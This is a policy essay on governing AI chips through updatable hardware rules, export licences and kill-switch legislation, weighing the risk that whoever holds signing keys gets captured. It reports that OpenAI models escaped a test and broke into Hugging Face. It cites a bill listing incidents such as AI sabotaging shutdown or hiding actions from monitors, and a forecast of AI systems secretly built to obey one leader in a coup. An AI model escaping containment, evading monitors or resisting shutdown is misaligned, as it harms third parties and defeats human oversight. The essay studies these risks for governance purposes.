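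Law can also reach chips after their sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come to need a new American authorisation if the data centre starts renting enough of their computing power to the wrong customers. BIS did this without a signature check or a guarantee processor. But the rule depends on operators to keep records and ask permission, so the legal text alone doesn't help a government that thinks an operator will lie, whereas a permanent meter would.

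The pace of change is therefore a strong objection to permanent enforcement but a weaker one to permanent verification. Meters can still go out of date, because someone has to define which operations belong to one training run, and developers may find ways to divide their work that the definition doesn't cover. But inspectors can reinterpret an old meter's readings, whereas they can't go back and change what happened once a chip has blocked a run or allowed one it should have blocked.

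But verification can detect a forbidden run only after it has happened, so if a single run could cause a catastrophe, there is still a case for enforceable rules that can be changed.

### What governments have agreed

Proponents of updatable rules want the hardware in place before the treaty, which is still a long way off as of early December 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

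Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

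On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

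None of this gives a chip anything to enforce. An incident channel is a means of communication. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is a real commitment, but a guarantee processor reading an AI chip's traffic can't detect whether an officer approved an attack. A rule that a chip could enforce would need a measurable limit, a definition of the computation being limited and a list of the chips covered. Neither government has published any of these. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI legally binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and risk assessment and sets no limit on computing.

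Hard-wiring a treaty limit today means guessing what governments will later agree to, and the history of the 600-gigabyte threshold suggests that the guess would be poor. Critics of updatable rules can answer that installing updatable hardware now creates the power to change the rules before anyone has agreed what that power is for.

The time governments take to agree also limits how much updating could achieve. A signed file can reach a data centre in seconds, but under Aarne and Petrie's basic design every approver has to agree on its contents. American officials, who needed no foreign government's consent, took about a year over each major revision of their thresholds. If several rival governments took two years to agree on a revision, and methods improved threefold each year, a training limit would become nine times looser between versions even on fully updatable chips.

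## How far future holders of the power can be trusted

Requiring several governments to agree slows changes and makes updatable rules less useful, but it also protects chip owners, because anyone who captures one government's key still needs the others to sign. Chip owners lose this protection if a single state holds the power. How much that matters depends on how someone would capture the keys and who could refuse.

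### Routes to a single key

Dalrymple suggests that the US government hold the only key for the first years. That key could, for example, be kept in an office of the Commerce Department.

To capture the power lawfully, someone needs only to win an election and appoint the people who run that office. Senators can reject the appointees, an inspector general can report abuses, and staff can resign instead of signing, but these checks can be weak. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly assessment, says that in 2025 the Senate often failed to check President Trump's appointments, and that he fired independent inspectors general across at least 17 agencies. Resignations only cause delay, because the next person in the job can use the same key.

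Anyone trying to seize this power unlawfully needs either a copy of the signing key or the obedience of its guards. An office can keep its key in a tamper-resistant device that won't sign anything unless several employees are present, so a thief or plotters would have to win over all of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this kind of obstacle. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems could do much of that work instead, and their makers could build them to obey one leader, perhaps secretly.

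This is a forecast, and nobody has carried out such a coup. But people who think AI will become powerful enough to justify controls on chips can't easily dismiss it. It especially applies to an authority that automates the signing, because no employee would be there to refuse. It also gives proponents an argument, since an honest authority could cut off the plotters' chips.

Someone who uses coercion to capture the power needs the key-holder to give in, as the FBI needed Apple to in 2016. That February, a judge ordered Apple to supply iPhone software, signed with Apple's key, that would let investigators guess a passcode without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to sign the software.

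### Dividing the key among states

Suppose three governments hold keys, and each has a 20% chance of falling to a captor during the life of the system. The figure is only an illustration. In the basic design that Aarne and Petrie describe, all three must sign a new rule, while a majority can extend the old one. If the captures are independent of one another, the chances work out like this:

| What the captors want to do | Governments they must capture | Chance with three key-holders | Chance with one key-holder |
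|---|---|---|---|
| Impose a new rule | 3 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Let the rules on every chip expire | 2 | 10.4% | 20% |
| Block a new rule | 1 | 48.8% | 20% |

Dividing the key therefore protects owners very well against abusive new rules. But it only halves the chance of a shutdown, and it more than doubles the chance that a captor can block a restriction the world needs.

Captures may also come in waves. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a wave in which each key-holding government has a 60% chance of capture, and that the risk outside a wave is low enough to keep each government's overall risk at 20%. The chance that captors hold all three keys is then about 2.5%, compared with 0.8% if captures were independent. That is still far below the 20% risk for a single government, so requiring several signatures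 remains a good defence against new rules even if captures are correlated.

Some governments could abuse the power without being captured first. Nord and colleagues place China among the countries with the lowest democracy scores in the world. Its leaders wouldn't need to overcome independent courts or win a contested election before using their signature for their own purposes. A unanimity requirement would have to rely on rivalry to prevent abuse, because the US and Chinese governments will seldom want the same abuse. They might occasionally, for instance if a smaller country were catching up with both of them. Neither government has much reason to use its influence to protect the other's dissidents.

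Some designs would also give owners little protection from their own government, however many states signed the rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss licences for individual devices, issued by the government of the place where the chip is used, and warn that these would give that government much more power over individual users. An opposition newspaper would again depend on a single key-holder. They see less room for abuse in a region lock, which requires a chip to prove that it is near an approved server. Whoever runs the servers can choose the permitted places but can't pick out one owner's chips within them. Someone who captured that power could still cut off a whole city.

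A state might also divide its own share, for example between the president, Congress and a court. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state could split its votes among independent representatives, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

### What officials did with export licences

No government has yet held an update key for AI chips. But the United States has long decided who may buy them, and its record since 2025 gives some idea of how officials use this kind of discretion.

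In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began an intense lobbying campaign. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) recounts that the administration reversed the decision within days of Huang meeting Trump in the Oval Office in July. Officials linked the change to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

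The administration went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both companies as Chinese military companies. The manufacturers had delivered none of these chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

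Within four months, a restriction that officials had imposed for security reasons became something they could trade for magnets and revenue. People who held an update key could bargain with chip rules in the same way. But the administration was using powers it already had, and Huang had a serious argument that the ban would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, so this isn't evidence of capture. Also, no one remotely shut down chips that their owners had already paid for.

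The reversals may do more damage to the case for updatable rules in another way, because that case assumes the authority will tighten the rules when a new danger appears and keep them tight. If a manufacturer can persuade officials to drop a restriction within a few months, the power to update is less useful even if nobody abuses it. Having several key-holders would help, because Washington couldn't loosen a shared rule alone.

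### Would a manufacturer refuse?

If the manufacturer signs the updates, its directors and executives might be the last people able to refuse a government. In November 2026, Nvidia's directors came under direct presidential pressure over a different matter.

Huang resigned that month after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was a spy. The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons* relays a report that Trump had phoned Huang and unsuccessfully urged him to resist removal. On 17 November the chairman said that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 20 November Trump publicly argued for Huang's return, and over the weekend he sent members of his administration to persuade the board, according to The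 Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The directors voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate Huang.

*Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*, by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, quotes the president telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." The news site Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting himself. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, he confirmed only that he had been represented there.

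The directors reversed themselves five days after ruling out Huang's return, although a president has no legal power to choose a company's chief executive. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a manufacturer to resist a president. But nobody is known to have asked Nvidia to change a chip, and the directors had commercial reasons to bring Huang back. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after he left, some employees wanted him to return, and the shares rose by more than 30% when he did. An order to disable customers' chips would threaten sales, so the board would probably fight it harder.

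Nvidia's executives may be less able to resist. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* describes how Nvidia promised that a new chief compliance officer would report to a board committee. A week later, it changed the plan so that the officer would also report to Huang, the chief executive. That officer would be poorly placed to refuse an instruction that Huang had accepted. Independent directors are also still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Those reports are unconfirmed, but spies would have a good reason to target him if Nvidia held keys to the world's AI chips.

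### How quickly courts can act

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the label had historically been reserved for foreign adversaries.

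Anthropic sued and obtained a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, an emergency-supply law, to force Anthropic to provide its technology. A government could try to use the same law against a company that held signing keys.

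A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

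The dispute shows that a company can refuse a government, stay in business and win at least part of its case, but the injunction took 27 days and the judgment six months. If the government had stopped renewing chip licences that lasted a few days, the company's data centres would have been idle for more than three weeks before a judge intervened. If the licences had lasted three months, an owner who learned of the refusal a month before they expired would have had a reasonable chance of getting a court order in time. Whether the courts are a real check on the people who issue licences therefore depends on how long the licences last.

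Someone who captures the power to change the rules can also comply with a court ruling and then do the same thing another way. After the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different legal provision, which Nord and colleagues describe as, in effect, circumventing the court. An update authority that lost a case over one ruleset could sign a slightly different one the same day, and the chip owners would have to sue again.

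The appeals court's reasoning is also relevant to chips. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude to stop it doing work the military needed. Anthropic's intentions didn't matter, noble or not, because the rule concerned only what the company does. Critics make a similar argument about chip rules. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models already running on national security systems, but an update authority would have continuing access to chips by design. A military with the Pentagon's fears would probably insist on chips without that access. Anyone who captured the authority and whose own forces had exempt chips could then restrict everybody else's chips without affecting those forces.

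### Legislatures and elections

Nord and colleagues score countries on a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, with a 24% drop in the last year. They write that a decline of this size took more than four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary. A component that measures how well the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the one for courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores combine many experts' judgements, and other experts might weigh the same events differently. But a change this fast is a warning against entrusting a long-lived power to a country just because its institutions look sound today.

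The scores for elections did not fall, partly because V-Dem assesses them only in election years. In a V-Dem Institute (2026) announcement of the report, Staffan Lindberg, who had recently been the institute's director, called the 2026 midterms "a critical test". On 3 November the president's party lost both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This is strong evidence that voters could still take power away from the president's party. The result was slow to take effect, however. The new Congress does not sit until January, and Trump put pressure on Nvidia's board nearly three weeks after the vote.

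The existing Congress was not entirely passive either. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released the records of the H200 approvals, but he did so on 19 November, and the records ran only to 11 May. If the approvals had been signed updates that took effect on installation, Congress would have learned of them about six months too late.

Elections have also undone captures elsewhere. Nord and colleagues list ten countries that are becoming more democratic again after a decline. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018 and lost it in 2022. In Poland, the Law and Justice party governed from 2015 until a coalition replaced it after the 2023 election. The new Polish government has restored some freedoms but has found parts of its predecessor's legacy hard to undo, and the country still scores below its 2015 level.

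These recoveries are encouraging for institutions, but less so for the owners of particular chips. Eight years is longer than most AI chips stay useful for frontier work, so an owner whom a government cut off in its first year might never benefit from the next election. A government that held the only key could also sign an update before leaving office that replaced its key with one belonging to a friendly private body. The new government could dismiss officials and repeal laws, but it couldn't take back control of the chips without that body's cooperation.

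### Foreign governments

There is little evidence about whether allies would restrain a captured key-holder, and the nearest precedent is discouraging. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between the world's banks. In August 2018 the European Union forbade European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November. European governments objected to the sanctions but could not reconnect the banks themselves.

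Chips could be designed to let allies do more than object. Aarne and Petrie describe an option in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. Under that option, the European Union could have kept Iran's chips running by signing the licences itself. Cryptography would have given the EU a check that its law did not. The EU would still have faced American retaliation for using that check, and SWIFT's decision suggests how persuasive that threat can be.

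### An illustrative threshold

The comparison between updatable rules and fixed ones can be written as a simple test. Updatable rules are better if

(chance that an unforeseen restriction is needed) × (harm it averts) > (chance of capture) × (harm the captor does).

The harm on the right is only what control over chips adds to the police, courts and export controls that the captor already has.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. If the risk of capture is *r* each year, the chance of at least one capture in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

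| Yearly risk of capture | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% |
| 3% | 14% | 60% |

An AI chip works for roughly five years, but an institution can last for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, dates from 1957. An update authority would probably outlive many generations of chips, each with the authority's public key built in, so thirty years is a reasonable period to consider.

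Nobody has measured *r*, but V-Dem's data offer a very rough starting point. In 2025, ten countries joined its list of those becoming more autocratic, which is about 7% of the roughly 145 that were not already on it. Most of these declines would never lead to the abuse of an authority over chips, but if one in four did, the yearly risk would be about 1.7%, between the two rows of the table.

The chance that a new restriction will be needed also grows over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that an unforeseen restriction becomes necessary, the chance is 9.6% over five years and 45% over thirty. The break-even figure is the chance of need divided by the chance of capture. If the captor would do more than that many times the harm that the new restriction would avert, updatable rules are not worthwhile.

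| How long the need and the power last | Break-even at 1% yearly capture risk | Break-even at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both last 5 years | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Both last 30 years | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The need lasts 5 years, the power 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A long horizon matters a great deal if the power to make new rules outlasts the need for them, but makes little difference if both last equally long. Suppose AI is dangerous in unpredictable ways for five years, after which better defences make new restrictions unnecessary, but the power to impose them lasts another twenty-five. With a 1% yearly risk of capture, updatable rules would be worthwhile only if a capture did less than 0.4 times the harm that the restriction prevented.

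### Where the test breaks down

The test treats need and capture as separate events, although an AI emergency could cause both. A frightened government might claim special powers, shorten the expiry period and hand the signing to a few trusted officials, perhaps with public support. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency that requires a new restriction, and a 5% chance of capture overall. If the two are independent, the chance of an emergency with an honest authority is 9.5%. But if the chance of capture is 40% in an emergency and about 1.1% otherwise, the overall chance of capture is still 5%, while the chance of an emergency with an honest authority falls to 6%. The expected benefit falls by more than a third, although the test's two probabilities have not changed.

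The left side also assumes that an honest authority would issue the restriction in time. If deadlock or lobbying blocked the restriction half the time, the benefit would halve, and so would every break-even figure in the table. Dividing the key lowers the risk of abusive rules but increases the risk of deadlock, so it affects both sides of the test.

The harms are harder still to compare, because the worst outcomes on both sides are permanent. A new restriction might prevent human extinction, while a captured authority might help a ruler stay in power forever. thedavidsj thinks tyranny could plausibly be worse, and many proponents of chip controls would disagree. Evidence about court rulings and export licences won't settle that disagreement, which can lead people to opposite conclusions even if they agree on every probability. If the break-even figure is 2, someone who considers tyranny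 half as bad as extinction should support updatable rules, and someone who considers it three times as bad should oppose them.

Some choices don't depend on how far future holders of the power can be trusted. If new restrictions were needed for only five years and the yearly risk of capture were 1%, ending the authority's power after five years instead of thirty would cut the chance of capture from 26% to 4.9% without giving up any protection. People who fear tyranny most and people who fear extinction most should both prefer that. But it is hard to know in advance when the need will end, and to make sure that whoever holds the keys by then can't extend their own term.

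## Whether refusing to build the power keeps it from existing

Never creating the keys is the surest way to stop key-holders from extending their own term. But this protects nobody if governments can get the same power another way, and proponents of updatable rules expect a frightened government to control AI whatever chip designers decide. Manufacturers, cloud companies and police already have parts of this power, and Congress is considering bills that would add more.

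### What a signing key can do today

Chip makers already hold the keys that sign their products' firmware, so a government that wanted to shut chips down could start by demanding that they use them. Apple's dispute with the FBI shows how such demands arise. Until 2014 Apple could extract data from locked iPhones, and prosecutors later counted at least 70 phones it had done this with for them. That autumn it released software that prevented it from doing this. But Apple still held the key that signs iPhone software, which let the FBI ask a California court in 2016 to make Apple use it.

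The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. Her order covered a single phone, but Manhattan's district attorney soon said he had 175 locked iPhones and wanted the same help. In March the government's lawyers suggested that if Apple didn't want to write the software, it could hand over its source code and signing key.

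The case also supports people who would not build the power at all. Giving up the ability to extract data didn't end the government's demands on Apple, but it made them public and much easier to resist. While Apple could extract data, it did so dozens of times with little publicity. Once it couldn't, the government had to ask for something new and contentious in open court. The FBI never got the software it asked for, and within two weeks of the California order a judge in New York rejected a similar request.

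A chip maker's key is also less useful to a government than Apple's was. The FBI had the phone and could install whatever Apple signed. AI chips are in their owners' data centres, and an owner who learns that new firmware requires a licence can keep the old version. Whoever captured the key would have to hide the licence lock in an ordinary-looking patch, which might work once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Those computers installed the update automatically. A careful data-centre operator tries new firmware on a few machines first, but a lock with a delayed trigger could pass that trial.

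A government that controlled a manufacturer could perhaps already disable a great many AI chips with a patch, but owners would then stop installing the manufacturer's patches. With expiring rules, the government could disable chips openly and repeatedly, even if their owners expected it.

### Closing a data centre

Governments can also send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. China did something similar to bitcoin mines, which are data centres full of specialised chips. As part of a national crackdown, the province of Sichuan ordered 26 mining operations in June 2021 to close within days, and the bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half within weeks. But researchers at Cambridge University estimated that by January 2022 China again had about a fifth of the world's mining, much of it apparently hidden.

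A government that refuses to renew a chip's rules or licence gets a similar result by quite different means.

| | Closing a data centre | Refusing to renew rules or licences |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days for one site, weeks for a country | Takes effect when the current permission ends, after minutes, days or months |
| Visibility | Staff, customers and neighbours notice | The owner notices, but the public may not unless somebody speaks up |
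| Selectivity | Everything in the building stops | Individual licences can single out one owner, and new rules can single out one kind of computation |
| People who must cooperate | Police, officials and technicians at every site | The people who control enough keys |
| Reach | The government's own territory | Every chip that needs the signature, in any country |

The risk of capture depends most on how many people are needed to use the power. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and closing each one takes twenty people. Closing them all would take 2,000 people, any of whom might refuse, warn the owner or call a newspaper. A national signing office might need only half a dozen people to do the same. It is less clear that the office would be faster, and if licences last three months, the police will usually be faster.

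The comparison looks different for rented chips. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before removing it from its servers. No officer entered a building, and Amazon's other customers were unaffected. A government that could pressure the few largest cloud companies could cut off nearly any tenant in the same way. A power built into the chips would therefore add least to a government's control over tenants. It would add more to its control over organisations that own their chips, including the cloud companies, and most to its control over owners abroad, because the US government can't send police to a data centre in Malaysia.

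### From locating chips to licensing them

Critics such as Vipra predict that a limited mechanism will grow into something stronger. The Chip Security Act is the best current test of that prediction. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Bill Foster and Ted Lieu among the co-sponsors. In March 2026 a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to put it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill and its final text was unpublished, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip measures had changed little.

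In June, Huizenga had offered a full text for the defence bill in the U.S. House's *AMENDMENT TO RULES COMM. PRINT 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI chips come with some way to verify that nobody has illegally diverted them. Nothing inside the chip would have to change. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or a reliable company could certify that it still had all its chips. Or a trusted server could "ping" the chip, timing a signal to it and back. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says a ping would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

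The June text would let Commerce locate chips and keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would give it no new means of disabling them. The requirements apply only to chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, so someone who captured these powers could do very little with them against opponents at home.

But the protection against a future kill switch is weaker than supporters suggest. The bill doesn't prohibit one, although the CAIS Action Fund describes it as doing so. The June text provides only that nothing "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. It could make the improvements compulsory within two years of an assessment. If the bill becomes law this month,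 the first round could produce new requirements as late as December 2030, and the last as late as December 2033. A future Secretary might argue that a lock prevents unauthorised use. Opponents could answer that the bill defines these mechanisms by their ability to show that a chip hasn't been diverted, which a lock doesn't do. Adding a sentence that bars the Secretary from requiring a kill switch would settle the question.

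So far, however, the bill has mostly shrunk. The U.S. House's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), a marked-up text from July of that year, could have allowed later mechanisms to serve any national-security or foreign-policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. The June 2026 text has no such provision. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original bill with the committee's version from March 2026. The deadline for the basic requirement had moved from 180 days to a year, and the first assessment of improvements from one year to two. The wording that the Secretary "shall" require improvements had been changed to "may". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise and wants a stronger bill, suspects that the chip industry's lobbying caused the delays. These changes are the opposite of what critics predict, at least while a bill is still in Congress.

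Foster's planned licensing bill would go further by requiring each advanced processor to check its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. Foster wanted licences from the start, though the bill may look like the expansion that critics fear. In May 2025 Reuters described his plan for rules that would both track chips and stop them from booting without a proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* called the boot lock significantly harder to build than the tracking. Congress took up tracking first, and Foster is now returning to licensing. He hasn't introduced the new bill, so it isn't clear whether it would cover chips inside the United States.

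Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of growth. The company presented it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance in different data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could help against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use it so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. In a year, an optional maintenance tool had become a compulsory means of enforcing export controls without a vote in any legislature.

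Fleet Intelligence is still modest. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, CBS News reports, and a single frontier training run may need about that many. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The tool's existence probably mattered less to the change than the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, who was about to face Congress over smuggled chips and his relationship with a suspected spy. The tool might have stayed optional for years without that scandal, though Nvidia would have had much less to offer Congress that week if the tool hadn't existed.

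The steps towards licences are separate decisions, then, but each makes the next one easier. An operating licence needs a chip that can prove its identity, a server for it to contact, a register of owners, and a circuit or program that stops the chip from running without a licence. A ping system and the Commerce register would supply most of the first three. The fourth is the hardest to build, and Congress would have to debate it. People who want to locate chips without ever licensing them have good reason to ask for an explicit prohibition now, while the bill's supporters still say they don't want a kill switch.

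### A shutdown power without special chips

Congress could also create a power to shut down AI by regulating the companies that run it. On 23 July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

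The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would also apply only if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such a company would need ways to block users, stop taking new requests, reduce the system's computing power, switch off single capabilities or shut the whole system down.

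The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps only after determining that a "covered incident" had happened and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Such an incident could be an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

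One of the conditions is very broad. An incident could also consist of an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer never intended, and The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action that the developer did not intend. AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a particular company could probably find something that qualified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He offers no precedent, but his concern is reasonable because the condition is so broad.

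The bill also has a gap that could exclude incidents its sponsors would most want to cover, such as the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to outside users. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Unlike a lock in the chips, this power leaves the company able to refuse. Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction against the Pentagon's designation. At $20 million a day, defying an emergency order for that long would cost up to $540 million, more than the smallest covered company would earn from its system in a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion could afford it. Neither company would have the choice if the licences on its chips had expired. The law could also lapse or be repealed without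 anyone having to replace hardware or sign a final update.

But the legal power would be nearly useless against people who hide. It depends on a known company that controls its own servers and would rather obey than pay the penalty. If someone stole a model and ran it in secret, or a foreign government ignored American law, nobody would carry out the order. Proponents of flexHEG want chips that enforce rules because of such cases. This weakens the claim that governments will get the power anyway. A law like H.R. 9917 would give someone who captured the power domestically much of what he wanted, since most of his likely targets would be companies within reach of his courts, but the parties to a treaty could use almost nothing in it to restrain each other.

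The government can sometimes restrict access to AI without a new law or any change to chips. In their statement, the sponsors mention that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports.

### How much delay refusal buys

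People who would build nothing can accept all of this and still answer that refusing delays anyone who wants the power. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, designing new chip hardware and replacing older chips with it takes 3.7 to 7.9 years. An American president who wanted a lock in every AI chip, and had to start from nothing, could finish within a four-year term only near the fast end of that range. If the locks were already installed, the president could use them as soon as his people held the keys.

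Petrie's firmware licences, which might be ready within a year, could make that delay much shorter. Owners willing to break the law might get around them, but most large companies would install what the law required. Refusing to build the power therefore delays control of chips held by smugglers and hostile states by years, but perhaps by only one year for chips held by a law-abiding cloud company, the kind of owner a domestic captor could control most easily. Even then, the captor would have to publicly order every owner to install the firmware, and each owner could go to court before complying.

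The value of delay also depends on whether the power is eventually built anyway. With an illustrative 3% yearly risk of capture, an update authority that existed for thirty years would have a 60% chance of being captured. If refusal merely postponed the authority by five years, the chance over the remaining twenty-five would still be 53%. At a 1% yearly risk, it would fall from 26% to 22%. Those are small gains, and the world would go without the authority's protection for five years to get them. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the power never gets built, because the danger passes or people find a better defence, the chance of capture falls to about 36% at the higher yearly risk and 15% at the lower. Refusal is therefore worth much more to someone who thinks the demand for chip controls may fade than to someone who thinks the power will be built eventually.

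If American companies leave locks out of their chips, a captured American authority can't use locks against their customers, but another government could still order its own companies to build locks into their chips.

The other benefit critics claim for refusing to build the power is that decisions would be made in public. Foster's licences would need hearings and votes, while an authority with updatable rules could impose something similar by signing a file. This is a real advantage, but officials and companies can sometimes impose restrictions without a vote. Commerce issued its November rule on remote access to chips as an interim rule, and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory with an announcement.

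Public decisions aren't always careful either. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. It has responded more slowly to the Hugging Face breach. Lieu and Moran had a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but it was still in committee at the end of November, although Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. A breach that killed people would put far more pressure on Congress, and Bostrom's warning about systems that governments build in a panic would then apply.

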